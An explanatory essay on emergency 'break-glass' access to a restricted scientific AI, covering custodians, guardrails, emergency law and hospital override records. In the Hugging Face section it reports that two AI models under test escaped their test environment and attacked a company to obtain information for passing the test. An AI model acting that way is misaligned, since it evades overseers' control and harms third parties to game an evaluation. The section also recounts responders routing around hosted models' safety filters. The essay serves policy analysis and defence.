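# Break-glass emergency access to a restricted scientific AI

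## What is break-glass access, and what would it open in a restricted scientific AI?

Break-glass access lets someone into a protected system in an emergency without the approval they would ordinarily need, on the condition that others can see who used it and judge the decision afterwards. Hospitals use it to let doctors open the records of patients who are not under their care. Companies use it to let engineers into a failing computer system when the usual way in has failed too. It could also apply to a powerful scientific AI that only approved people may query. In a pandemic, a health agency might need answers sooner than the people who control the AI can approve its request. The procedure is still hypothetical for AI, and most of the evidence about how it would work comes from medicine, computer security and emergency law.

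Under ordinary access control, a person or rule decides whether a user may do something before they can do it. Break-glass access drops that prior check. Instead, the user must identify themselves, the system logs what they do, and someone with the power to impose consequences reviews the log afterwards. Without that review, nobody would check how the access was used.

The Identity Defined Security Alliance's *Break Glass Accounts* traces the term "break glass" to the sign on a fire alarm and applies it to emergency computer accounts. Anyone can break the alarm's glass, whether or not there is a fire, but nobody can break it by accident or hide the damage afterwards.

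People now use the term for arrangements that skip the normal approval but differ a good deal in how much checking their designers keep. The health-record system in *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) does not require the patient's consent in an emergency, but it still looks for verified evidence of the emergency and releases only the records that bear on it. *The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025), which concerns corporate systems, goes further and requires several authorised people to agree before an emergency account gains any powers.

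### Correcting afterwards instead of checking first

Dean Povey, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, made an early and unusually explicit case for break-glass access. *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix* (Povey, 1999) begins with an employee who has a deadline to meet. The employee arrives early, finds the printer settings altered, and cannot print a project proposal because only the absent administrator may edit the settings file. The administrator would usually be right to keep users out of that file, but that morning the rule makes the employee miss the deadline.

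Povey sorts users' actions into three groups. The system explicitly allows legitimate actions. It explicitly forbids dangerous actions because these amount to accidental damage or malice. Questionable actions need privileges the user does not normally hold, but may be proper. Conventional security is pessimistic and blocks all questionable actions. Under what Povey called optimistic security, the system still blocks dangerous actions but allows and records questionable ones. If one turns out to have been improper, it is up to an administrator to repair the damage, warn or punish the user, or withdraw the privilege.

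Povey considered this sensible only when users are generally trustworthy, the need arises rarely, and the administrator can recover from whatever damage a user does. In Povey's view, accounting systems face too much risk of fraud to qualify, but health care is collaborative and short of time, and might do better to fix problems afterwards.

Most of Povey's engineering dealt with recovery. In the formal model, every questionable action needs a matching action that returns the data to a valid state, and the system writes both to a log that users can add to but not alter. The prototype, a Unix program called tudo, copied a file to a protected area before letting a user change it. Restoring a file was not always enough, however. If a user loosens the permissions on the system's password file and the administrator later tightens them again, the administrator can never be sure what the user did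 while the permissions were loose.

Povey's model has a further limit that matters more for an AI. It protects data that people change, but not data that people read. The model builds on work by David Clark and David Wilson, who separated the commercial aim of keeping data correct from the military aim of preventing disclosure. An administrator can restore an altered file but cannot undo a disclosure.

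This does not fit well with the example Povey used to present the idea at a workshop that September. Zurko recorded the example in *New Security Paradigms Workshop (NSPW '99)*. On a stormy night, the only bridge to a hospital is down, and the night staff need information they are not normally allowed to see. The computer blocks them, and the patient dies. The example is a strong argument for giving the staff access, but what they need is to read information, and no later correction can undo that. Hospitals that let staff override access limits therefore have to rely on identification and the threat of consequences rather than on repair, as Povey's model did.

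Povey's paper does not use the phrase "break glass", but Povey's approach and break-glass access had been linked by 2010. *Dynamic, Flexible, and Optimistic Access Control* (Peisert and Bishop, 2010) treats "break-the-glass" techniques as earlier attempts at the same balance between giving people enough access to do their jobs and giving so much that it invites breaches.

American law, meanwhile, had made emergency access compulsory in health care. The HIPAA Security Rule, the federal standard for protecting electronic health information, was published in the Federal Register (2003) in February 2003. Its stated purpose was to protect the availability of health information as well as its confidentiality. The current text, in the eCFR's *Technical safeguards*, lists procedures for obtaining necessary health information during an emergency as "Required", while encryption of stored records is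 only "Addressable", which leaves an organisation some latitude. The same section requires a unique identity for each user, proof that users are who they claim to be, and a record of activity, so the regulation provides for both emergency access and the means of tracing who used it. Bricker's *HIPAA Security Regulations*, a law firm's reprint of the official commentary, shows that emergency access was already in the proposed rule.

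The HIPAA Security Rule doesn't clearly prescribe break-glass access in the sense of one clinician overriding one restriction. Its technical safeguards don't use the phrase, and "emergency" there can mean something much larger. Compliancy Group's *Emergency Access Procedures Under the HIPAA Security Rule*, a vendor's guidance page, lists power failures, disasters and cyberattacks as the occasions for emergency access. Clinician override has still become established practice, and *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) calls it "a recognised clinical requirement".

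### The AI and its custodians

Break-glass access to a restricted scientific AI would open the ability to ask it questions, which is less definite than the existing record a hospital's emergency procedure opens. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes the leading example of such a system, the Scientist AI, as an alternative to AI agents, which pursue goals by acting in the world. A Scientist AI would instead explain and predict. Its world model would generate theories that account for the data, and its inference machine would use those theories to estimate how probable an answer is, keeping no memory of earlier queries. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues want the system to speed up research, including in health care, and to check the actions that other AI systems propose.

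A restricted scientific AI is a system of this kind that only approved users may query, because some of its answers could help someone cause mass harm. Access is restricted even though the AI only answers questions, because the design is meant to stop the AI from acquiring goals of its own and has no effect on the user's goals. The 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues describes a user who asks how to build a dangerous new weapon, acts on the answer, reports what happened, and asks again. The user supplies the goal and carries out the AI's plan, so together they form the kind of agent that the design was meant to avoid. The AI's honesty doesn't prevent this, because accurate answers help such a user more than evasive ones.

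LawZero, the nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded to develop the idea, also excludes deliberate human misuse from its safety argument. Its paper *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical argument that, under stated assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a system that does harm through hidden aims. Both the paper and LawZero's public announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), state the exclusion.

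The 2026 design does contain a filter on answers, which its authors call a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, the system estimates the probability *p* of a specified harm if the answer goes out, and the probability *p₀* of the same harm if the system stays silent. It converts each to log-odds and takes the difference:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) − log(*p₀* / (1 − *p₀*))

If the difference exceeds a set threshold, the system returns no prediction. In a hypothetical example, an answer that raised the chance of a mass-casualty event from 1% to 2% would score about 0.7, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 would withhold it.

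This is useful, but the harm estimate depends on the information the system has about the request. Someone who poses as a vaccine researcher might get an estimate that is too low. The training method is supposed to teach the AI to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", which should help. But a system that only answers questions can weigh a claim without being able to check it, for example by calling the applicant's employer.

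The 2025 paper assigns the handling of misuse to technical guardrails, law, and security measures around the system's use. One such security measure could be a custodian, a person or body that controls who may query the AI. In ordinary times, the custodian's review is the normal approval. The custodian would establish who the applicant is, what the question is for, whether a less dangerous source would do, and how the applicant will store and share the answer.

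In the statements considered here, LawZero has treated access as a question of governance but has not specified who may ask what. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio lists intentional misuse among the dangers the organisation hopes to reduce. In *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, Goldman (2026) reports Bengio's view that LawZero faces difficult decisions about whom to collaborate with, how to share the work, and how to keep it from becoming "a tool of domination". LawZero's board is there to help with those decisions.

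Break-glass access would let a user past the custodians' access controls, but it need not switch off the guardrail. If the guardrail stays on, it may block some of the questions that justified the emergency access.

### What break-glass access is not

Custodians who are worried about delay have other remedies, some of which are easy to confuse with break-glass access. They could review requests faster, meeting tonight instead of next week. This is still normal approval, because the custodians decide before the AI answers, and if they refuse, the user gets no access. Povey describes the equivalent in an office, where the user finds a benevolent administrator to do the job, but the administrator is sometimes away or too busy.

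Custodians could instead give trusted users a standing exemption, letting certain laboratories query the AI whenever they like, even when there is no emergency. This works well for needs the custodians can foresee but poorly for one-off events. Povey made the same complaint about programs that are given special privileges in advance. A standing exemption also gives attackers a permanent target. *The Data Enclave Advantage* attributes a breach at Microsoft to an attacker who used an account with standing high-level access, and therefore recommends emergency accounts that hold no permissions until someone activates them.

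An emergency shutdown closes access to an AI, while break-glass access opens it. A mistaken shutdown interrupts and delays work, but the operators can usually restart the system, whereas an answer released by mistake may be impossible to take back. So even if one worried person should be able to stop an AI, it does not follow that one worried person should be able to open it.

### An invented outbreak

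The following case is invented. Seven custodians hold a scientific AI, and normal approval takes ten working days. On a Thursday evening, a national health agency with no approval on file finds it is dealing with an unknown respiratory virus. It asks the custodians for help within hours.

Many of the agency's questions are harmless, such as how quickly the illness is likely to spread or how many hospital beds a region will need. But some answers that would speed up vaccine development are also hazardous outputs, meaning answers that could help someone cause large-scale harm if they spread. They are hazardous even when the agency acts in good faith, because its staff will save the answers, discuss them and send them to partner laboratories, and a leaked answer is as dangerous as one that a criminal obtained directly.

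Normal approval could sort the harmless requests from the hazardous ones, but it would take two weeks. An emergency channel would let the agency start the same night. The channel is the set of standing rules and systems that make break-glass access possible. An invocation is one use of the channel, from the request to the closing of the file.

This case meets only some of Povey's conditions. The agency's scientists are few and professionally known, so most of them are probably trustworthy, provided that the caller really is the agency. The need should be rare, since unknown viruses do not appear every month. However, the case does not meet the recovery condition. Povey's distinction between questionable and dangerous actions also fails here. An optimistic system allows questionable actions but still blocks dangerous ones, and a single answer from this AI can be both, depending on who reads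 it.

If a hospital clerk opens a neighbour's record out of curiosity, one patient loses some privacy. The hospital can discipline the clerk and tell the patient, but it cannot make the clerk forget. A hazardous output in the wrong hands cannot be unseen either, and it could harm a great many people who never had any dealings with the agency or the AI. Later review could not undo the disclosure, but users who expect scrutiny have a reason to be careful, and a quick reviewer might find copies before they spread far. A hospital can accept some wrongful openings so that doctors are never locked out, because each one does limited harm, but the AI's custodians cannot accept them on the questions that matter most.

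## Does a restricted AI need an emergency channel?

Custodians could refuse to build an emergency channel. An impostor could then never get access by claiming a crisis, but a real health agency might be kept waiting while people died. Nobody has yet had to ask a restricted scientific AI for help in a pandemic. The closest cases are a cyberattack in July 2026 and an argument about a hypothetical missile.

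### The responders whom the guardrails blocked

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, found an intruder in its production systems that July. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous system of AI agents had got in through a malicious dataset, collected passwords and keys, and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. The responders had a log of more than 17,000 events and wanted AI models to help work out what the intruder had done.

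The responders first tried frontier models, the most capable on the market, which providers run on their own servers. Analysing the attack required submitting real attack commands and malicious code, but the providers' guardrails blocked these requests because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", as Hugging Face put it. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. The team estimated that it then did in hours what would usually take days. The switch also kept the attack data and the stolen credentials from leaving the team's systems.

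The attack turned out to come from two models that OpenAI was testing. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) recounts OpenAI's announcement that the models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face to get information that would help them pass the test.

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, drew a broad lesson from the refusals, telling Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that "open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission." Forlini points out that Delangue's business depends on open models. Hugging Face was more cautious in its own disclosure. It wrote that the episode was no argument against safety measures on hosted models, and advised other defenders to prepare for incidents by vetting a model they could run themselves.

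The Hugging Face case is good evidence that access controls can turn away people with a real emergency. It is weaker evidence for break-glass access, because an automated filter, not a slow custodian, rejected the requests based on their content. Skipping an approval step would not have prevented the refusals if the filter had stayed on. The responders' account doesn't mention asking a provider to lift the block, so it is unclear whether someone with the authority to lift it could have helped in time.

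The refusals also seem to have done Hugging Face little harm because it had a substitute, which a health agency might not have. If a downloadable model could answer the same questions as the restricted AI, the agency could use that model instead, but there would be little point in the restriction. Restricting the AI protects more when no other model can answer those questions, but then a refusal would leave the agency with no alternative. So the stronger the case for restricting an AI, the more important it is to allow access in real emergencies.

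### The Pentagon's hypothetical missile

The other case concerns what a custodian should promise before an emergency. Anthropic supplies its Claude models to the US military under terms that rule out autonomous weapons and the surveillance of US citizens. Pentagon officials wanted the company to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, put a hypothetical to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in early December 2025. If hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could stop them, would Anthropic refuse to help because of its rule on autonomous weapons?

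People familiar with the administration told Albergotti that Amodei's answer was to check with Anthropic during the attack. *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*, a Washington Post story in The Philadelphia Inquirer, has a similar account from a defence official, who summed up the reply as saying that officials could call Anthropic and the company would work it out with them. In that version, the weapon was an intercontinental ballistic missile and the meeting was in January.

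Anthropic calls the account "patently false". Its spokesman told Albergotti that all the contract language it had proposed would have let its models support missile defence, and sources familiar with the company's view said it had offered an exception for that purpose. What Amodei said remains in dispute. The officials are unnamed, Anthropic has an obvious interest in its own version, and the two reports disagree about the month and the missile.

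Still, each side's account describes a possible emergency arrangement. If the user has to call, the custodian keeps control of every case, but someone must answer the phone and decide before the missile lands. A written exception removes that delay but covers only emergencies that both sides foresaw. An AI that only answers questions cannot intercept a missile, and an outbreak develops over days rather than minutes. A phone call could therefore be fast enough for a health agency, provided the person who answers has the authority to approve the request and can verify who is calling.

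On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:01 pm that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. A senior official told Albergotti that if Anthropic refused, Hegseth would invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it and would also label the company a "supply chain risk". Congress designed the 1950 Act to let the government take charge of civilian manufacturing in wartime (Kahn, 2026, *In its fight with the Pentagon, Anthropic confronts one of the biggest...*). The government used it to obtain protective equipment and vaccines during the COVID-19 pandemic, and to make AI developers share information about safety tests in 2023. Hegseth was threatening to use it to obtain a version of Claude without restrictions.

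The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that experts disagreed about whether the Act could reach that far. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the two threats "incoherent" in a post on X quoted by Kahn, because one treated Anthropic as a danger to the supply chain and the other treated it as a critical asset. The government later designated the company a supply-chain risk and Anthropic sued, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI.

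The dispute gives only limited support to the argument that custodians should build an emergency channel before a government forces one on them. If Anthropic's account is right, an emergency exception was already on offer and did not settle the matter, because the Pentagon wanted general permission. "You can't lead tactical ops by exception," an official told Albergotti. Hegseth's threat also came during a contract negotiation, with no attack under way. An emergency channel can meet a government's need for help in a crisis, but not a demand to control the system at all times.

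Governments can cut off access too. RUSI recounts that on 12 June the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company suspended access for every customer to comply. A foreign health agency that relied on an American-held AI could lose its emergency channel in the same way, whatever the custodians had promised.

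### What the current programmes publish

OpenAI and Anthropic already run programmes that resemble normal approval, in which they vet applicants before giving them models or capabilities that the public cannot use. The main public pages on GPT-Rosalind, Claude Mythos, Project Glasswing and Daybreak described no urgent route into these programmes in the last months of 2026, up to early December. The companies may have privately agreed urgent terms with particular customers.

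GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's family of models for life sciences research, is the closest of these to a restricted scientific AI. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* sets out the procedure for getting access. An applicant verifies its organisation, describes its research and intended use, and waits for OpenAI's reviews. An owner or administrator at the organisation must then accept the terms, acknowledge the pricing and authorise activation. Research, the tier for frontier biology, needs a further review even if the organisation is already approved for Discovery, the tier for everyday scientific work.

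OpenAI gives no target time for any of this, but once an approved organisation changes a user's permissions, the change takes effect within about five minutes. That is fast enough for an emergency, and nearly all of the delay comes from people deciding whom to trust.

Public-health bodies get no faster review. OpenAI invites government and public-health teams to request "reviewed access" for research, preparedness and resilience work. On the form, *Request access*, OpenAI says only that a team member will review the submission and follow up. The health agency in the invented outbreak would fill this in on Thursday evening without knowing when it would hear back.

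Anthropic publishes more about how long its reviews should take. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026), announced in April, gave selected companies and more than 40 other organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had decided not to release generally because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In October the company moved Glasswing's members into the top tier of a wider scheme, the *Cyber Verification Program*, which now also covers newer Mythos models. Anthropic aims to review applications within two days for the lowest tier, Defense Access, and within two weeks for Red Team Access, which covers offensive testing, but it warns that reviews are running late. It sets no target for the top tier, where it reviews every applicant together with the US government.

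Incident response falls under Defense Access, so a company under attack might get an answer in two days, but Hugging Face's intruder got into several clusters within a weekend. A customer who wants to use Mythos through a cloud provider waits about five more business days after approval. The programme wouldn't help a health agency, because it relaxes the cybersecurity safeguards but not the biology ones.

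When someone applies to Anthropic for a higher tier and already qualifies for a lower one, the company grants the lower tier while it reviews the application. Anthropic doesn't present this rule as an emergency measure, but it would be worth copying in an emergency. Custodians could give a health agency access to the harmless part of the AI at once and take longer to decide on the rest.

Daybreak is OpenAI's programme for cyber defenders. OpenAI lists incident response among the uses of its lower tier, Daybreak Blue, and tells users to contact Support if a safeguard unexpectedly blocks a clearly defensive request. Someone in Hugging Face's position could therefore ask Support for help, but OpenAI doesn't promise how soon Support will act. In August, OpenAI also told applicants that they could not retry or appeal a failed verification and that Support could not override the result.

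Both companies accept that emergencies matter. After attacks on American water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities Daybreak access, technical help and up to $1 million in credits, according to its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). In August both companies signed an open letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. The letter calls on frontier AI companies to give defenders their most capable response models during major cyber incidents, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

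The programme pages include no procedure for applying that principle. A defender reading them would not learn who decides that an incident is major, whom to call, or when the extra access would end. The water utilities got help because OpenAI chose to offer it. Such offers may work well for victims whose troubles make the news, but a small utility or a foreign health ministry might never find out that it could ask for help.

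### Three answers from emergency law

Constitutional lawyers have long argued about whether a government should write emergency powers into its rules. Oren Gross's *Chaos and Rules* (Yale Law Journal, 2003) sets out the main options, and custodians have much the same options on a smaller scale.

The AI's custodians could hold that the ordinary rules are enough, a view Gross calls "business as usual". The usual American example is *Ex parte Milligan* (1866), in which the Supreme Court held that the military could not try a civilian in Indiana while the ordinary courts there were open. The Court wrote that the Constitution is a law "equally in war and in peace". Under this view, every request would go through normal approval, however urgent, so an impostor would gain nothing by claiming an emergency.

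People under enough pressure tend to bend rules that allow no emergency exceptions, and to do so without admitting it. The Court decided *Milligan* after the Civil War had ended, when it was easier to be firm. A custodian with a health minister on the phone at midnight and no emergency procedure might well open the AI anyway and file the decision as an ordinary approval. The record would hide the exception, and the next applicant could cite it as a precedent. I expect this would happen more often than an outright refusal.

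Custodians have an advantage over governments here because they can make the ordinary rules work much faster. A legislature may be unable to meet and deliberate within hours, but seven custodians can arrange for some of them to be available every night.

Gross instead favoured what he called the extra-legal measures model, in which the rules contain no emergency exception. An official may break the rules if they believe nothing else will avert a disaster, but must then admit it openly. The public, usually through its representatives, decides whether to ratify the act or punish the official. In 1861, for example, Abraham Lincoln enlarged the army and navy without waiting for Congress, told Congress he had acted "whether strictly legal or not", and got its approval afterwards.

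Gross thought this would protect the ordinary law, because an act everyone acknowledges is illegal doesn't change what the law permits. The official also can't be sure of forgiveness, so has reason to hold back unless the danger is plain. Ratification is the weak point, because people who have just come through a crisis may forgive almost anything, particularly if the harm fell on someone else. After several such pardons, officials will come to expect them.

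Applied to an AI, the model has further problems. Unlike an official, who can break a law by giving an order, a custodian can break an access rule only if the system physically allows it. Somebody would therefore have to hold a working key that they were forbidden to use. An attacker could steal that key, and because the rules did not provide for its use, nobody would have designed a log or a time limit for it. It is also unclear who would ratify the breach, since custodians have no electorate and their colleagues might be too lenient. Openness is harder too, because although the custodian could announce that they had opened the AI, publishing the question and the answer might spread the information that made it dangerous. Even an honest refusal to ratify the breach would not undo a hazardous output.

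The remaining option is to provide for the exception in advance, which Gross groups under "models of accommodation". The rules state who may declare an emergency, what powers follow and how they lapse. Bruce Ackerman would require a larger legislative majority each time the powers are renewed. Break-glass access takes this approach, so its designers can add logs and limits before anyone is frightened, and users know what they will have to answer for.

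Justice Robert Jackson made the classic objection in his dissent from *Korematsu* (1944), the Supreme Court decision that upheld the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. Jackson wrote that a military order would probably not outlast the emergency, but that once a court had approved the principle behind it, that principle "lies about like a loaded weapon" for any authority with a plausible claim of urgent need. A written emergency channel poses a similar danger. Impostors can learn from it exactly what to claim, and legitimate users who are merely impatient can use it as a respectable way to skip the queue.

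I think a written provision is still the best of the three options for custodians, mainly because the other two are likely to produce exceptions too, but without logs or limits. This argument supports writing down how the custodians will handle an emergency, which need not include letting anyone skip their approval. Whether to allow such a bypass depends on how often people would use it for real emergencies and how much damage the other uses would do.

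### When a bypass does more good than harm

Suppose that a real emergency use averts 1,000 units of harm and that a misuse costs 100,000. The numbers are invented. Let *q* be the share of invocations that respond to a real emergency, and *m* the chance that any one invocation leads to misuse, including a leak from an honest user. The average benefit of an invocation is then

1,000 × *q* − 100,000 × *m*

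and the channel pays for itself as long as *m* is less than *q* / 100. If every use is real, the chance of misuse must stay under 1%. If only one use in ten is real, it must stay under 0.1%.

A channel with a misuse rate of 0.5% falls between these limits. Over 1,000 invocations, it would produce about five misuses, causing 500,000 units of harm. If all the invocations were real, they would avert 1,000,000 units, twice the harm caused, and the channel would be well worth having. If only 100 were real, they would avert 100,000 units, and the same five misuses would do five times as much harm as the channel averted.

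The tenfold fall doesn't depend on the invented numbers. Whatever the harms are, cutting the real share to a tenth cuts the tolerable chance of misuse to a tenth. A needless invocation therefore weakens the case for the channel even if nothing goes wrong, because it carries the same risk of leaking a hazardous answer without averting any harm. In practice, *m* would probably rise as *q* fell, since some false emergencies would come from impostors. The nearest evidence on *q* is the share of hospital overrides that turned out to be real emergencies.

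Custodians would also find it hard to show that misuse was below the limit. Statisticians use the rule of thumb that if an event doesn't occur in *n* trials, they can be about 95% confident that its true rate is below 3/*n*. The custodians would therefore need about 300 invocations without misuse to show that the rate was under 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it was under 0.1%. A channel for pandemics would never come close to either figure, and a leak could go unnoticed for years. The custodians would have to rely on the channel's design and on evidence from other fields rather than on its record.

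The calculation also favours the bypass by assuming that the agency would get no help without it. Suppose instead that the custodians could approve an urgent request within a few hours, and that an answer at that point would avert 900 of the 1,000 units. The bypass would then avert only 100 more. If every use were real, it would be worth having only if it raised the chance of misuse by less than 0.1 percentage points. If one use in ten were real, the limit would be 0.01 percentage points. Much of the case for a bypass therefore depends on how good the alternatives are.

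### Alternatives to a bypass

The most obvious alternative is an on-call review board, which would speed up the normal approval process. A few custodians take turns being reachable at all hours and decide urgent requests within, say, two hours. Computer security teams already work this way. After the July attack, Hugging Face improved its alerts so that a serious warning reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

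Unlike a bypass, a board can ring the agency back on a published number or suggest a less dangerous question that would serve the same purpose. But reviewers who have just woken up and have a minister on the phone may approve whatever they are asked to approve, and each shift needs someone who understands virology well enough to spot a hazardous request. The disaster that creates the emergency could also cut off the board.

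The custodians can shorten the board's work in an emergency by vetting likely users beforehand. Lawfare describes a similar 2025 proposal for cybersecurity, a "rapid response force of keystone defenders" formed through small, trusted coalitions between AI developers and organisations such as Apple and the Linux Foundation. Those organisations would use AI to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers found them. Custodians could similarly vet national health agencies by checking their staff, their data security and a number to call back. Unlike a standing exemption, this would keep the board's review of each question, but that review would be all the board had to do during the emergency.

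Custodians could also approve certain queries in advance, and Anthropic has done something similar with Mythos. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users can steer the model directly, and that the risk is much lower if they receive only a specific output, such as a patch for a flaw. Anthropic's partners build tools that run Mythos in the background and give users the patch, with no way for them to request an attack instead.

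For an outbreak, such a tool might take case counts and return a forecast of hospital beds. The custodians could open it to any health agency without waiting for an emergency. If a useful forecast averted 100 units of harm and a misused one caused 100, the tool would do more good than harm at any misuse rate under 10%, even if only one use in ten were useful. But somebody has to think of the question beforehand, and an unknown virus is likely to raise questions that nobody anticipated. The inputs also need care, because a tool that accepts free text or any genetic sequence could let a user submit a hazardous question through an approved form.

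The custodians could go further and obtain some answers before anyone needs them. OpenAI is doing part of this through its *Rosalind Biodefense Program*, which offers researchers and public health teams free use of GPT-Rosalind to work on preparedness and medical countermeasures. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes the aim as building tools for jobs such as early detection and epidemiological modelling before the next biological threat emerges. A health agency that already had such a tool would have fewer reasons to query the restricted AI on the first night.

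However, prepared answers go out of date, and they can cover a new virus only to the extent that it resembles known ones. Hazardous answers shouldn't be stored in advance, because a thief could take them without access to the AI. Instead, the custodians could review the hazardous questions in advance without putting them to the AI. For example, they might agree that a vetted agency facing a confirmed outbreak may ask about a particular family of viruses, and under what storage rules. The board would then only need to confirm that the outbreak was real and that the caller was the agency.

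Together these measures would cover most of what the health agency needs on that Thursday evening. It could consult prepared plans immediately and run its bed forecasts within minutes. The on-call board could decide the vaccine questions before midnight, or sooner if the custodians had already vetted the agency. To solve Hugging Face's problem, the board would have to be able to adjust the guardrail as well as admit the user.

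A bypass would still be useful if the board could not be reached, which could happen if a cyberattack or a widespread power failure cut the custodians off while the AI was still running. A second board in another country would cover many such failures, and would probably be safer than letting the agency approve itself. A bypass would also be useful if even two hours was too long to wait, but this seems rare for an AI that only answers questions, since its users still have to make and distribute whatever it helps them design. Custodians who build a bypass should therefore expect to need it very rarely, and should be suspicious if people start using it often.

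## What happened when hospitals let staff override access limits?

Hospital staff have used break-glass access often enough for researchers and auditors to count the uses. In Norway and Portugal, staff came to use it routinely to read records. In Australia, most of the uses that auditors examined overrode nothing, because the patients had never restricted their records. Much of the case for a bypass depends on *q*, the share of uses that were real emergencies. None of the counts measures *q*, but they give some idea of it.

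The doctoral thesis *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009) explains that hospitals allow overrides because care is too unpredictable for strict access rules to fit every case.

### One override, step by step

The São João Hospital Centre in Porto, the second-largest hospital in Portugal, introduced an override for genetic reports in May 2009. A 2005 law lets only professionals whose speciality directly concerns genetics read such reports, and the hospital's ethics commission and board decided who qualified. *Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses* (Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues, 2013) describes what happened when anyone else tried to open one.

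Suppose a heart specialist outside the authorised group clicks on a patient's genetic report. The system blocks access and shows a warning that explains the override, the law behind it and the possible consequences. If the doctor closes the window or presses the decline button, the report stays shut. To open it, the doctor must give a reason. The choices are "I belong or should belong to the authorised group", an urgent need to see the report, or a reason the doctor types in. The system then opens the report and logs who opened it and why.

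The doctor reads the report before anyone else is involved. In systems of this kind, an e-mail, text message or phone call can alert a responsible person, who then investigates whether the access was justified. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* lists much the same parts for clinical overrides in general. A hospital could also require a fresh login just before the record opens, to stop staff from using a colleague's unattended computer, but this would not help where colleagues know each other's passwords.

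The review of overrides is the hardest part to observe from outside. Ferreira and colleagues had five years of Porto's logs and still had to ask whether anyone checked the reasons staff gave, and if so who, when and how.

### Norway: an exception that became routine

Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a Norwegian hospital whose record system relied heavily on exceptions to its access limits. Staff used these exceptions so often and so widely that Rostad and Edsberg no longer considered them exceptions. This is normalisation, in which an exception gradually becomes an ordinary way of working.

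*Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, a later review, cites a Norwegian study in which staff had opened about half of 100,000 patient records by self-authorisation, which means granting themselves access outside the usual procedure. About 45% of the system's users had done this. Even if they all had good reasons, a procedure that nearly half of users need is effectively routine.

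Frequent use also made overrides harder to check. Rostad and Edsberg concluded that auditing the log for misuse was not feasible, because the log was huge and staff had given ready-made or uninformative reasons. The informative reasons did show what staff were trying to do, which gave the hospital a starting point for meeting those needs through ordinary access.

Norway's auditor general, Riksrevisjonen, found similar problems eight years later. Its report *Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler* covers four large hospital trusts, in Oslo, Bergen, Trondheim and northern Norway. In April and May 2014, the auditors watched staff in 16 departments log in and open records.

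The trusts had three types of access. Normal access opened the records of patients a department was treating. Activated access, which required a reason, also covered patients who had not yet arrived, had already left or were in another department. Emergency access also required a reason and covered every patient in general medicine, psychiatry and addiction treatment. Staff generally knew little about the three types or when to use each. One psychiatric nurse in Trondheim did not know that activation would open records in general medicine.

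The Oslo and Trondheim trusts did not use emergency access, probably because activation already gave staff most of what they needed. In one Oslo department, activation opened records throughout the system, which the auditors compared to emergency access. In Trondheim, even nurses could activate records in both psychiatry and general medicine. The lack of emergency accesses at these two trusts therefore does not show that staff were restrained.

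The recorded reasons were uninformative here too. Staff told the auditors that the preset reasons did not fit their work, and all the systems accepted any word or character as a reason. In northern Norway, when one person activated access to a record, other staff could also open it through normal access for 24 hours without giving a reason.

At two of the trusts, staff had borrowed each other's user names and passwords. This happened in three of the four Oslo departments, and happened repeatedly in one Bergen department until a reorganisation in 2013. Break-glass access relies on the threat of consequences, and shared passwords undermine that threat because the log shows the account's owner, who may not be the person who opened the record.

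Reviewers seldom looked at the logs. The northern trust made 45 checks in three years, and Trondheim estimated that it made about ten a year. Oslo had more than 100 million lookups a year, and would have needed nearly 1,000 full-time reviewers to examine them all at one minute each. All four trusts told Riksrevisjonen that their methods were unsuited to detecting snooping. Trondheim had found its cases through specific suspicions and patients' tips.

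Some hospitals now use software to search the logs for unauthorised access. At one large academic medical centre, it flagged 444 staff in the first seven months of 2018, according to *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access*.

Bergen came closer to a workable review. It had a separate type of emergency access, usually reserved for doctors, and someone reviewed that log every month, although the trust's other checks were sporadic. Keeping emergency access separate from everyday exceptions gave Bergen a log that a person could read. The penalties for misuse could also be serious. The northern trust recorded 22 breaches of its rules on patient records between 2011 and 2013, and it dismissed two people and gave nine written warnings.

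### Porto: did the warning change anything?

The Porto logs cover the 18 months before the override began and the 44 months after, so they give some idea of whether the warning discouraged people. In the earlier period the hospital did not enforce the restriction, so anyone using the system could open a genetic report.

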